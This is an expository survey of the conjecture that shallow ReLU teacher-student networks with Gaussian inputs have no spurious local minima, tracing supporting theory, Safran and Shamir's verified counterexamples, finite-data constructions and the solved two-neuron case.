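The weights at odd orders above 1 are zero because [z]₊ = ½z + ½|z|, and |z| is an even function. For even p ≥ 2 the weight is ((p − 3)!!)²/(2πp!), where (p − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to p − 3, or 1 when p = 2. A footnote in Ge and colleagues' paper squares this product one time too many, so its values are too large from order 6 onwards.

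Orders 0, 1 and 2 account for about 98 per cent of the total weight of ½, but they may not identify the teacher's neurons. Take three orthonormal teacher vectors vᵢ with sum s, and let the student's vectors be wᵢ = ⅔s − vᵢ. These are also orthonormal and have the same sum, so they match orders 0, 1 and 2 exactly, but every student vector is at least 48 degrees from every teacher vector. By the closed form, the loss is about 0.024, compared with 1.23 for a student whose vectors are all zero. This point is not a local minimum, since rotating the three student vectors together around s lowers the loss. But any further improvement has to come from the fourth and higher orders, which have little weight.

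Results about individual tensor losses do not settle the conjecture. The known spurious minima for orthonormal targets at order three are not direct counterexamples, because order three has zero weight in F. In 2017, Ge and colleagues knew of no analysis of the least-squares landscape for any single order above two. Even if every term had a benign landscape, the sum might not, because gradients from different orders can cancel at a wrong answer. The sum could also lack a spurious minimum that one term has on its own. Ge and colleagues instead used the expansion to design a different loss and proved that all its local minima are global.

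## Why the conjecture seemed likely

By 2017, phase retrieval, matrix recovery, tensor decomposition and dictionary learning all had losses with provably good landscapes, and a ReLU network with Gaussian inputs looked like a natural next case. Research on neural networks also supported the conjecture, with theorems about networks that had simpler activation functions or more weights than data, an analogy with a model from physics, and partial results on the ReLU loss itself. Training also usually worked. But each of these depended on a condition that is not part of the conjecture.

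### Linear networks

A linear network with one hidden layer outputs W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are its weight matrices. The output is linear in x, but the loss is nonconvex in the weights because the two matrices are multiplied together. In 1989, Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that every local minimum of the squared loss is global for these networks, and they conjectured the same for deeper linear networks.

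Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that conjecture for any depth and any layer widths, provided that the outputs have no more dimensions than the inputs and the data are not degenerate (for example, the inputs must span the whole input space). With two or more hidden layers, the landscape is still not benign because of the non-strict saddles mentioned earlier.

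Training a linear network with one hidden layer is a matrix factorisation problem. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels are Bx for some matrix B, the expected squared error is ‖W₂W₁ − B‖², the loss for factorising a fully observed matrix. Extra layers only add more factors. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) simplified Kawaguchi's proof by showing that every local minimum of a deep linear network corresponds to a local minimum of a shallow one. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extended the result to every convex differentiable loss, under some further conditions. The result can fail for convex losses that are not differentiable.

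Linear networks seemed relevant because, as Kawaguchi notes, experiments by Saxe and colleagues in 2014 had found that deep linear and nonlinear networks behave similarly in training. However, the proofs use the fact that a linear network's loss depends on its weights only through their product. Replacing every ReLU in the conjecture with the identity function turns the loss into

½‖Σᵢ wᵢ − Σⱼ vⱼ‖².

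This loss is convex, and any student whose weight vectors have the same sum as the teacher's matches the teacher exactly. Apart from a factor of ¼, it is the order-one term in the expansion of F into tensor losses. The information that distinguishes the teacher's neurons is in the higher-order terms, which the loss of a linear network lacks.

### Networks that square

A neuron that squares its input is nonlinear, but a network of such neurons is still a matrix problem. Its output is

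Σᵢ (wᵢᵀx)² = xᵀMx, with M = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ,

so fitting it to data is matrix sensing with the measurement matrices xxᵀ. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) uses this connection.

In July 2017, Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee proved in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* that the empirical squared loss of such a network has a benign landscape for every finite dataset, whatever the labels. The student needs n ≥ 2d neurons and fixed output weights, with at least d positive and at least d negative. If a teacher generates the labels and all output weights have the same sign, d neurons are enough under some conditions on the data. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, later removed those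 conditions for output weights of 1 and allowed any smooth convex loss. Their paper appeared three months after the ReLU conjecture was refuted, so it did not contribute to the original hope, but it makes the mechanism easy to see.

Suppose the output weights are all 1, the network has at least d neurons, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The gradient of the loss with respect to M is then R, the average of (xᵀMx − y)xxᵀ over the data.

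1. The gradient with respect to wᵢ is 2Rwᵢ, so at a critical point Rwᵢ = 0 for every neuron. If the weight vectors span all d dimensions, then R = 0.
2. If they do not span, they must be linearly dependent, because there are at least d of them. Some numbers aᵢ, not all zero, then satisfy Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0. Moving each wᵢ to wᵢ + taᵢz, for any vector z, leaves the output unchanged to first order in t. To second order, the loss changes by t²(Σ aᵢ²)zᵀRz. At a second-order critical point this cannot be negative, so R has no negative eigenvalue.
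3. The loss is convex in M. For any other positive semidefinite matrix M′, it is therefore at least its value at M plus ⟨R, M′ − M⟩. Step 1 gives ⟨R, M⟩ = 0, and step 2 gives ⟨R, M′⟩ ≥ 0, so no M′ does better.

The theorem's width condition also holds in the conjecture's setting, where a teacher with d orthonormal vectors and a student of matched width give n = d. With squaring neurons, the landscape is therefore benign. The argument fails for ReLUs because no d × d matrix determines the network's output. Suppose the teacher's vectors are e₁ and e₂, and the student's are (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2. With squaring neurons, both networks compute x₁² + x₂², so the student's loss is zero. With ReLUs, its loss is about 0.16, compared with 0.66 for a student whose vectors are both zero.

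The ReLU student must match tensors of infinitely many orders. The loss is still convex in the whole sequence of tensors, but the sequence has infinitely many independent entries, so no finite number of neurons can span the space of these sequences the way d vectors span the input space.

Under suitable conditions, gradient descent on squaring networks also reaches a small error on new data. In *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020) worked out how the chance of recovering a narrower teacher depends on the teacher's width, the input dimension and the number of samples.

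### The spin-glass analogy

The broader hope that a large network's local minima are all nearly global drew on the theory of spin glasses, magnets whose spins are irregularly aligned. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input, multiplied by the weights along the path and by a switch. The switch is 1 if every ReLU on the path is active and 0 otherwise. They then made several assumptions:

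- Every switch is on with the same probability, independently of the inputs.
- Each path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network many paths start from the same input.
- Most weights are redundant, the distinct ones are spread evenly over the network, and their squares have a fixed sum.

With these assumptions, the absolute loss and the hinge loss (a standard loss for classification) both reduce to a sum of products of H weights with random Gaussian coefficients, where H is the number of weight layers. This sum is the energy of a spherical spin glass. Mathematicians had already proved that, with very many variables, nearly all local minima of this energy have values in a band that starts at the global minimum. Critical points above the band are saddles with many directions of descent.

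For a network with one hidden layer, H is 2 and the energy is a random quadratic form. Its critical points on a sphere are the eigenvectors of a matrix, and only the pair with the lowest eigenvalue are minima. The model therefore has no spurious minima for shallow networks, whatever the teacher. This supports the conjecture less than it appears to, because the simplified loss no longer contains the target values or the nonlinearity, as Kawaguchi points out.

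The independent switches remove the nonlinearity. A real ReLU neuron is active exactly when wᵀx is positive, so its average output over Gaussian inputs is ‖w‖/√(2π), or about 0.4‖w‖. If an independent coin flip decided whether the neuron was active, positive and negative values of wᵀx would cancel and the average would be zero. Averaging over the coin flips turns Σ [wᵢᵀx]₊ into ½Σ wᵢᵀx, which is a linear network.

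Kawaguchi used this reduction for deep ReLU networks. He kept only the assumptions about the switches and averaged the output over the switches before squaring the error. The resulting loss has no spurious minima, but only because it is the loss of a linear network.

In *Open Problem*, presented at the 2015 Conference on Learning Theory, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether some of them could be dropped. Their theory also concerns networks whose size tends to infinity, while the conjecture covers networks of every size. In the original paper's experiments, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each of several widths from 25 to 500 hidden neurons on shrunken images of handwritten digits. The final test losses, after rescaling, varied less as width increased. They concluded that poor local minima are a major problem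 for small networks and gradually matter less as networks grow.

### More weights than data points

Other theorems depend on how the size of the network compares with the number of data points, N. The simplest is in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014). If the last hidden layer has at least N neurons, its outputs on the N data points will usually be linearly independent. One can then leave the hidden layers at their random starting values and fit only the output weights, which is a convex problem with a solution that fits the data exactly. Livni and colleagues stress that such large networks would overfit.

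Soudry and Carmon (2016) needed far fewer neurons in *No bad local minima*. They studied leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a fixed nonzero slope instead of setting them to zero. They also multiplied each neuron's output on each data point by a random factor. With one hidden layer and N ≤ nd, the training error is zero at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable, for almost every dataset and choice of factors.

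The proof uses the fact that, near a differentiable point, each neuron stays on the same linear piece for each data point. The network's output is therefore linear in the first-layer weights once the output weights are multiplied into them. Setting the gradient to zero gives one linear equation in the N errors for each of the nd weights. When nd ≥ N, the only solution is almost always that every error is zero.

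Soudry and Carmon's condition is realistic for large networks. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had about 17 million weights in the layer that matters for their theorem on deeper networks, and was trained on 1.2 million images. In Soudry and Carmon's experiments, ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no random factors reached zero classification error on the training data once nd exceeded N.

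However, the result does not extend to the population loss. A student with six neurons and six inputs has 36 weights, so a zero gradient gives 36 equations that the errors must satisfy. With 36 data points or fewer, these equations normally force all the errors to be zero. With 1,000 points, they leave at least 964 dimensions of possible errors. The population loss averages over infinitely many inputs, so no finite network has enough weights.

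Other theorems of this type have the same limitation:

- Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, proved that almost all local minima are global in deep networks with one layer wider than N and no increase in width after it. The activation function must be analytic and strictly increasing, which excludes ReLUs. The word "almost" matters, since Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, constructed spurious minima in sigmoid networks. A path that never goes uphill leads out of each of these minima.
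- For squaring networks, Du and Lee showed that n(n + 1)/2 > N is enough to make the landscape benign after adding a tiny random penalty to the loss. For 1,000 data points, that means 45 neurons.

Experiments with few data points could look like direct support for the conjecture. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues trained student networks with the same width as their teachers on 100 Gaussian inputs in 10 dimensions. The neurons used the function log(1 + e^(10z))/10, which never differs from a ReLU by more than 0.07. For each width, they drew ten random teachers and made ten runs per teacher. With 13 or more neurons, every run reached a global minimum of the empirical loss.

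But 13 neurons with 10 inputs have 130 weights, more than the 100 labels, so a student can fit the data without finding the teacher's neurons. The chance that all ten runs succeeded rose above one half between 11 and 12 neurons, just after the number of weights exceeded the number of data points. The result therefore fits the theorems about small datasets and gives little information about unlimited data.

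### Partial results on the ReLU loss

Some researchers studied ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, but the positive results that Safran and Shamir list all cover restricted cases. One is the single-neuron network, which has no interaction between student neurons.

One restriction keeps several neurons but removes most of that interaction. According to Ge and colleagues, Alon Brutzkus and Amir Globerson assumed in 2017 that the hidden neurons read separate groups of inputs. To see what this does, suppose that the i-th student neuron and the i-th teacher neuron both read only group i. Weight vectors from different groups are then always orthogonal, so for i ≠ j

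g(wᵢ, wⱼ) = ‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖/(2π),

and the same formula holds for g(wᵢ, vⱼ). These terms depend only on lengths. Turning wᵢ changes nothing except g(wᵢ, vᵢ), so turning it towards vᵢ lowers the loss, just as for a single neuron. Once every student vector has the right direction, the loss is a convex quadratic function of the lengths, and its minimum is zero. As long as each group has at least two inputs, so that the vectors have room to turn, there are no spurious minima.

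In the conjecture, every neuron is connected to every input, so turning one student vector towards a teacher vector also changes its angles with the other student vectors. If those angles shrink, the terms g(wᵢ, wⱼ) increase and can cancel the gain from moving closer to the teacher vector.

Other results concern the neighbourhood of the solution. Ge and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues used tensor methods to find a good starting point, and that Li and Yuan assumed weights close to the identity matrix. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that gradient descent started close enough to the teacher converges quickly for a range of smooth activation functions. For an orthonormal teacher with 50 neurons, 50 inputs and 500 data points, with all constants set to 1, the starting weights would have to lie within about 0.03 of the teacher's, whose total norm is about 7. Such a guarantee holds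 however many spurious minima exist farther away.

### Experience with training

The most common reason for optimism was that neural networks trained well in practice. Choromanska and colleagues write that researchers who repeatedly trained large networks got very similar performance each time, which suggested that any local minima were about equally good.

Relative to their tasks, these networks were much larger than the ones in the conjecture. AlexNet had about 50 parameters for every training image. Livni and colleagues list using a larger network than necessary among the standard tricks for making training succeed, along with changing the activation function and penalising large weights. Choromanska and colleagues recall that researchers in the late 1980s and early 1990s worked with relatively small networks whose training was often unreliable. This was part of the reason many of them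 moved to methods with convex losses.

Livni and colleagues had already deduced from earlier work that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every two-layer ReLU network from arbitrary inputs, even when such a network (the teacher) generates the labels. Any guarantee of efficient learning therefore had to rely on special properties of the inputs or the teacher. The conjecture was about Gaussian inputs, and the known hardness results do not apply when both the inputs and the teacher are sufficiently restricted.

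Livni and colleagues also tested the effect of width. They generated data from a random teacher with 60 ReLU neurons and 150 inputs, then trained students with 60, 120, 240 and 480 neurons. Stochastic gradient descent converged much faster for the wider students, but Livni and colleagues do not say that the student with 60 neurons got stuck. Later papers, including Safran and Shamir's, nevertheless cite this experiment as evidence that training can fail when the student has the same width as the teacher.

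The failed runs that Ge and colleagues reported in November 2017 were stronger evidence, because they trained their student network, which was as wide as the teacher, on fresh samples at every step. The teacher had 50 inputs and 50 neurons, with the identity matrix as its weights.

They then trained a different student on data from a ReLU teacher. Its activation function contained only the second- and fourth-order Hermite terms of the ReLU, and they kept its weight vectors at length one. Training recovered the teacher's weights, up to the order of the neurons. Gaussian data and stochastic gradient descent were therefore not enough to explain the earlier failure. This suggested that the landscape of the ReLU loss was responsible, but did not prove that it had spurious minima.

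## The counterexamples

The failed training runs only suggested that spurious minima exist. Safran and Shamir supplied the missing proof in December 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Their theorem concerns the population loss F from the conjecture, with an orthonormal teacher v₁, …, v_k in k dimensions:

**F has spurious local minima when n = k for every k from 6 to 20, and when n = k + 1 for k = 8 and every k from 10 to 19.**

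These sizes come from a computer search. Smaller networks and the pair k = 9, n = 10 are missing because the search found no spurious minimum there, though no one had proved that none exists. For k = 2, the later theorem of Li and colleagues excludes spurious minima with both student vectors nonzero. With other teachers, spurious minima can occur at smaller sizes. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs one for a student with three neurons.

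### How the proof traps a minimum

Safran and Shamir had no closed-form solution for the critical points, so they searched for one numerically. Gradient descent only comes close to a critical point, and a tiny gradient does not prove that a minimum is nearby. For example, the function eˣ has a tiny slope when x is very negative, but it has no minimum anywhere. The proof therefore combines a bound on the gradient with bounds on the second and third derivatives.

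1. Gradient descent proposes a point w, which stands for the whole list of student vectors. This step can use ordinary computer arithmetic, because the later steps check the point itself.
2. The closed form of the gradient gives an upper bound ε on its length at w.
3. A calculation with the Hessian at w gives a positive lower bound λ on its smallest eigenvalue.
4. A further calculation gives an upper bound B on the third derivative in every direction, at all points within some distance α of w.
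5. These three numbers show that F is higher everywhere on a small sphere around w than at w itself, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere.
6. A bound on how much F can change inside the sphere shows that the loss there is positive, so the minimum is not global.

Rounding errors could invalidate these checks, so Safran and Shamir used software that guarantees a chosen number of correct digits. The eigenvalue bound was the hardest part, because the Hessian has 36 rows for n = k = 6 and 400 for n = k = 20. They computed its eigenvalues and eigenvectors in ordinary arithmetic, then bounded the difference between the true Hessian and the matrix rebuilt from them. By Weyl's inequality, changing a symmetric matrix by a matrix of norm e moves each eigenvalue by at most e. Subtracting the total error from the smallest computed eigenvalue therefore gives a safe value for λ.

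Bounding the third derivative requires care because F is not smooth where a student vector is zero or two student vectors coincide. The bound B depends on the size of the region around w, and the final radius in turn depends on B. To avoid this circularity, Safran and Shamir fixed α at one thousandth of the length of the longest student vector, calculated B, and then checked that the final radius was smaller than α.

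The fifth step uses a Taylor expansion. For every unit vector u and every distance t up to α,

F(w + tu) ≥ F(w) − εt + ½λt² − (B/6)t³.

The slope can lower the loss by at most εt, while the curvature raises it by at least ½λt². Once t exceeds about 2ε/λ, the curvature term is larger, and the cubic term is still negligible if ε is small enough. Safran and Shamir took the radius

r = [3λ − √(9λ² − 25Bε)]/(2B),

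which is close to 25ε/(12λ) when ε is tiny. On the sphere of this radius, F is everywhere higher than at w. A continuous function has a lowest value on a closed ball, and here that value cannot occur on the boundary. It therefore occurs inside, at a local minimum.

### The case of six neurons

For n = k = 6, take the teacher's vectors to be the coordinate vectors. Descent found a student with

w₁ = (−0.6015, 0.2245, 0.2245, 0.2245, 0.2245, 0.2245),

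w₂ = (0.3080, 0.9867, −0.0504, −0.0504, −0.0504, −0.0504).

The vectors w₃ to w₆ have the same form as w₂, but with the large entry in positions 3 to 6, respectively. Each of the vectors w₂ to w₆ is about 18 degrees from a different teacher vector. The remaining vector, w₁, is about 140 degrees from the remaining teacher vector, v₁.

Safran and Shamir's program confirmed that the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at this point is at least 0.004699. Their formula for the third-derivative bound gives B of about 59 for student vectors of lengths 0.78 and 1.04. They report a radius of r = 1.12 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a gradient of length at most about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that distance from w, the slope can lower the loss by at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the curvature raises it by at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. The cubic term is about two thousand times smaller than either.

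The loss at w is about 0.0251. By the bound from the sixth step, the loss changes by at most about 4 × 10⁻¹³ inside the ball, so the local minimum also has a loss of about 0.0251. The global minimum has a loss of zero.

The point fits the teacher fairly well. Its loss is a tenth of the 0.25 that a student would have if it matched five teacher neurons exactly and left its sixth vector at zero. In the earlier expansion of F into tensor losses, the terms of orders 0, 1 and 2 contribute only about 0.003 to the loss, because the student's vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another and their sum is close to the sum of the teacher's vectors. Orders 4 and above contribute the remaining nine tenths.

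*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, by Chulhee Yun, Suvrit Sra and Ali Jadbabaie, calls Safran and Shamir's result "empirical". That describes how Safran and Shamir found the point, but not how they verified it. If the software's arithmetic is correct, the six steps prove that the minimum exists. They do not explain why it exists, and each network size needs its own computation.

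### Higher dimensions and random teachers

The theorem extends to inputs with any number of dimensions d > k. Adding zeros to the end of every student and teacher vector leaves the loss and the length of the gradient unchanged. The new Hessian consists of the original Hessian and a separate block for each added dimension, and these added blocks are all the same n × n matrix. Safran and Shamir therefore had to check only one extra dimension. For k = 6, the smallest eigenvalue of the added block is about 0.2, so gradient descent can't escape the minimum through the extra dimensions.

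Spurious minima also occur when the teacher's vectors are only nearly orthonormal. Independent Gaussian vectors in high dimensions are almost orthogonal and have almost equal lengths, so after rotation and rescaling, the loss is a small perturbation of the loss for an orthonormal teacher. A small enough perturbation leaves the loss at the centre of the sphere below the loss on its surface, so a spurious minimum remains inside. For the sizes in the theorem, a random teacher has a spurious minimum with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᶜᵈ for some constant c > 0, once d is large enough.

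Safran and Shamir do not say how large d must be. For k = 6, the bounds guarantee only that the loss on the best-placed sphere exceeds the loss at the centre by at least about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The argument may therefore need an enormous d, although the true barrier is probably much higher than this.

The same reasoning shows that more data will not remove these minima. If a large sample brings the empirical loss close enough to F throughout the ball, the empirical loss also has a local minimum inside. Only the values of the loss need to converge, not its derivatives, so the kinks of the individual neurons do not matter.

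### How often descent finds them

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for every pair of sizes with k ≤ n ≤ 20. They drew the entries of each starting vector from a Gaussian with variance 1/k, so the vectors had lengths of about one. The step size was 0.1, and each run continued until every neuron's gradient had length at most 10⁻⁹. They used the closed form of F, so limited data and gradient noise did not affect the results.

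The final losses fell into two groups, with none between 0.001 and 0.01. Safran and Shamir treated points with losses below 0.001 as global minima and applied the six-step check to the rest. The table includes only verified spurious minima.

| Teacher width k | Runs ending in a spurious minimum, n = k | Average loss there | Runs ending in a spurious minimum, n = k + 1 | Average loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
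| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 | none found | – |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.1% | 0.021 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 | 0.1% | 0.018 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.021 | 0.3% | 0.016 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 | 10.1% | 0.032 |
| 17 | 89.7% | 0.027 | 20.9% | 0.031 |
| 19 | 93.4% | 0.031 | 49.1% | 0.027 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 0.033 | not tested | – |

At k = 6, the three unsuccessful runs all reached the point described above, up to the order of the neurons. At k = 20, another 0.9 per cent of runs ended at points that the program could not verify. The minima for larger networks also curve more strongly, with the average smallest eigenvalue rising from 0.0047 at k = 6 to 0.038 at k = 20. The minima are highly symmetric, with many equal entries, but they would survive a small perturbation.

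One extra student neuron helps a great deal for small k, but much less as k grows. With two or more extra neurons, no run ended in a spurious minimum, but this doesn't rule out such minima. If each run had a one in 1,000 chance of reaching one, a set of 1,000 runs would still find none 37 per cent of the time. At n = k + 1, the share of runs that end in spurious minima rises from near zero for small k to one half at k = 19, and the same could happen at n = k + 2 for teachers wider than those tested. Safran and Shamir acknowledge that larger networks may have such minima.

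These percentages do not apply to networks used in practice, which are usually deeper, have trainable output weights, and are often much larger than the task requires.

Students at the spurious minima also predict the labels well. A model that always outputs the teacher's average has a loss of 1.02 for k = 6 and 3.41 for k = 20. The average losses in the table are about 2.5 per cent and 1 per cent of these values. Such a student might be good enough for prediction, but it does not recover the teacher's neurons. These minima are compatible with the broader conjecture about nearly global minima.

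### Counterexamples with finite data

Spurious minima of the empirical loss have been known for longer, and the constructions differ mainly in their assumptions about the network and the data. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed that even one neuron can have them in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1996). Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu constructed small datasets that produce them in small networks in *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016). Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie showed that they exist for ReLU networks with one hidden layer on almost every dataset. Ding, Li and Sun constructed them for networks of any width and depth in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019), published in a journal as *Suboptimal Local Minima Exist for Wide Neural Networks* (2022).

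| | Network | Inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auer and colleagues | one neuron with bounded output | specially chosen | no weights fit them exactly |
| Świrszcz and colleagues | one to three ReLUs, or two sigmoid neurons | specially chosen, 5 to 10 points | specially chosen |
| Yun and colleagues | one hidden layer of at least two ReLUs | any distinct points | any that a linear model cannot fit |
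| Ding and colleagues | any width and depth, smooth activation | almost any, if there are enough points | chosen to suit the inputs |

Auer and colleagues used the flat parts of the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is almost constant when z is far from zero. Take a neuron σ(wx) and two data points, x = 10 with label 0.55 and x = 0.7 with label 0.25. The first point fits exactly at w ≈ 0.02, and the second at w ≈ −1.57. Near w = −1.57, the neuron's output on the first point is almost zero and hardly changes with w, so the second point alone determines the slope of the error. The squared error therefore has a spurious local minimum there of 0.30, compared with 0.064 at the global minimum near w = 0.01.

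Adding data points on other scales adds more minima, and in d dimensions one can place a separate set of points on each axis. The numbers of minima from each axis then multiply, so N data points can produce ⌊N/d⌋ᵈ minima. For example, ten points in two dimensions can produce 25. The theorem requires labels that the neuron cannot fit and a bounded loss, which excludes ReLUs with squared error. Auer and colleagues proved that a sigmoid neuron has no spurious minima when some weight vector fits all the labels exactly. The teacher–student setting guarantees a perfect fit, so their example was not relevant to the conjecture.

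One of the examples of Świrszcz and colleagues needs only a single ReLU and five data points:

(5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3), (−1, 3).

The model is v[wx + b]₊ + c, with all four parameters trainable. At w = 1, b = −3, v = 1 and c = 0, it fits the first three points exactly and outputs 0 on the last two, for a total squared error of 18. After any small change to the parameters, the ReLU is still inactive on the last two points, so their squared errors add up to (c + 3)² + (c − 3)² = 18 + 2c². The total therefore cannot fall below 18, so these parameters are a local minimum. Changing w to −7 and b to −4 turns the ReLU around, which fits the last point instead and reduces the total error to 14.

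Spurious local minima were harder to find for sigmoid networks. Świrszcz and colleagues fixed the weights of a network with two hidden neurons and ran gradient descent on the data points until the gradient with respect to the weights almost vanished. This gave ten points for which the network appears to have a local minimum with 40 per cent accuracy, while other weights reach 80 per cent. They list nine positive Hessian eigenvalues, the smallest about 0.0008, but unlike Safran and Shamir, they do not bound the third derivatives.

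They also trained small networks on a flattened version of the exclusive-or problem, which has four points in two classes. Gradient descent solved it in 16 per cent of runs with two ReLUs and in 86 per cent with seven. Extra neurons helped here too, but 14 per cent of runs still failed with seven neurons, which is more than the number of data points.

### Almost every dataset

Yun and colleagues showed that ReLU networks have spurious local minima on ordinary data, not only on specially built datasets. They assumed one output, distinct data points, trainable biases and output weights, and labels that no linear model fits exactly. Under these assumptions, the empirical loss has infinitely many spurious local minima, each with the same loss as the best linear model.

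A network can have a spurious local minimum with only three data points, x = −1, 0 and 1, labeled 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLUs fit these labels perfectly, because [x]₊ + [−x]₊ = |x|. Suppose instead that every hidden neuron has weight 0 and bias 1, and that the output weights add up to ⅔. The network then outputs ⅔ at all three points, for a loss (half the total squared error) of ⅓. After any small change to the weights and biases, every neuron is still active on all the data, so the outputs still lie on a straight line. No straight line fits better than the constant ⅔, so this setting is a spurious local minimum.

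The argument works for any number of neurons. For other datasets, the construction starts from the least-squares line or plane and shifts the biases until every neuron is active on all the data. To prove that the resulting point is not the global minimum, Yun and colleagues used two ReLUs facing in opposite directions. These can raise the predictions slightly on one side of a dividing line and lower them on the other, which no linear model can do.

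These minima are not strict, since many nearby weights give the same outputs. Yun and colleagues note that an earlier theorem of Venturi and colleagues rules out strict spurious minima when the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are data points. A network this wide can therefore leave such a minimum without the loss ever rising, but gradient descent will not move away from it, because the gradient there is zero.

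The construction does not transfer to the conjecture, because no ReLU without a bias is active on every Gaussian input.

### Any width, with smooth activations

Smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, have no exactly linear pieces. In 1995, Xiao-Hu Yu and Guo-An Chen published a theorem stating that a sigmoid network with one hidden layer and at least as many neurons as data points has no spurious minima. Ding and colleagues first tried to extend such results. They proved that for many activation functions there are no spurious minima with one or two data points, but the proof did not work for three. This led them to a counterexample, which also disproves the 1995 theorem.

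The same three data points illustrate their method. Every sigmoid neuron has weight 0, bias 1 and a positive output weight, so that the network again outputs ⅔ everywhere. These outputs are too low by ⅓ at x = −1 and x = 1, and too high by ⅔ at x = 0. Because a sigmoid curves downwards at positive inputs, changing a neuron's weight from 0 to a small δ changes its output by a constant, a multiple of x and a negative multiple of δ²x², plus much smaller terms.

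The constant and the multiple of x cannot reduce the loss, because the errors sum to zero and are uncorrelated with x. The term in x² lowers the outputs at −1 and 1, where they are already too low, so it increases the loss. The point is therefore a local minimum for any number of neurons. Two steep sigmoids, one rising on each side of zero, fit the labels almost perfectly. The construction needs at least three data points, because with two, errors that sum to zero and are uncorrelated with x would all have to be zero.

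The theorem extends this idea to networks of any depth whose last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The number of data points must exceed d(d + 3)/2, where d is the input dimension, so ten-dimensional inputs require more than 65 points. The theorem holds for almost any inputs, but the labels must satisfy an exact condition that depends on those inputs. In the example, the labels are uncorrelated with x. Randomly perturbing the labels would almost always break this condition. Ding and colleagues removed this restriction for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs. They showed that a whole region of possible labels produces spurious minima, even when the network has at least as many neurons as data points.

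Wide networks can have spurious minima too, so Ding and colleagues conclude that the absence of such minima may not be what makes these networks easier to train.

An experiment in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) comes closer to the conjecture's setting. It uses finite samples of Gaussian inputs, labels from a ReLU teacher with 10 neurons, and a small penalty on the squared weights. The researchers counted how many of the activation regions described earlier contain a spurious minimum. The share was close to zero for very wide students but reached about one tenth for narrower ones. The probability that training fails can differ from this share, because descent can enter some regions far more often than others and can leave a region before reaching its minimum.

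## The structure of the bad minima

Safran and Shamir's proof shows that spurious minima exist but does not explain what keeps a student network in them. Later work has explained much of this and has also proved the conjecture for a case with two neurons.

### Two neurons

In October 2026, Li and colleagues classified the critical points of F for two student neurons and two unit teacher vectors at most 90 degrees apart. If both student vectors are nonzero, every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction of negative curvature. The earlier proof by Wu and colleagues covered only orthogonal teacher vectors and student vectors of length one.

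The new proof first reduces the dimension. At a critical point, the parts of w₁ and w₂ outside the teacher's plane must be parallel, so all four vectors lie in a three-dimensional subspace. If either student vector lies outside the plane, neither can have a component along v₁ − v₂. This leaves only two-dimensional problems, which Li and colleagues solved completely. For orthogonal teacher vectors, their formulas give the following critical points.

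| Student vectors | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ and v₂, in either order | 0 | global minimum |
| tilted 29° from the bisector, on opposite sides of the teacher's plane, each of length 0.847 | 0.074 | saddle (needs three or more inputs) |
| one along the bisector, of length 1.511, and one directly opposite, of length 0.097 | 0.086 | saddle |
| both along the bisector, with total length 1.511 | 0.0885 | saddle |
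| both directly opposite the bisector, with total length 0.097 | 0.657 | saddle |

The fourth row is the collapsed student that Tian had found. Two student vectors along the bisector act as a single neuron whose length r is the sum of theirs. This neuron is 45 degrees from each teacher vector, so the closed form gives

F = ¼r² − 0.755r + 0.659.

The lowest loss on this line is 0.0885, at r = 1.511, no matter how the two neurons divide the length. If they divide it equally, moving one towards v₁ and the other towards v₂ lowers the loss, which has curvature −0.596 in that direction. Moving them apart at right angles to the teacher's plane also lowers the loss, with half that curvature.

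Li and colleagues also proved that gradient flow reaches the teacher's vectors from almost every starting point. When the starting weights are small and roughly equal in length, both student vectors typically first turn towards the bisector, approach this saddle and then separate.

The classification leaves out student vectors equal to zero, where the loss is not differentiable, but none of these points is a local minimum. Suppose w₂ is zero and w₁ is not. Moving w₂ a small distance ε in the direction opposite to w₁ keeps g(w₁, w₂) at zero, because g is zero for opposite vectors, and increases the overlap with at least one teacher vector. The loss therefore falls in proportion to ε. If both student vectors are zero, moving either one towards a teacher vector lowers the loss. The conjecture is therefore true for k = 2 at these angles.

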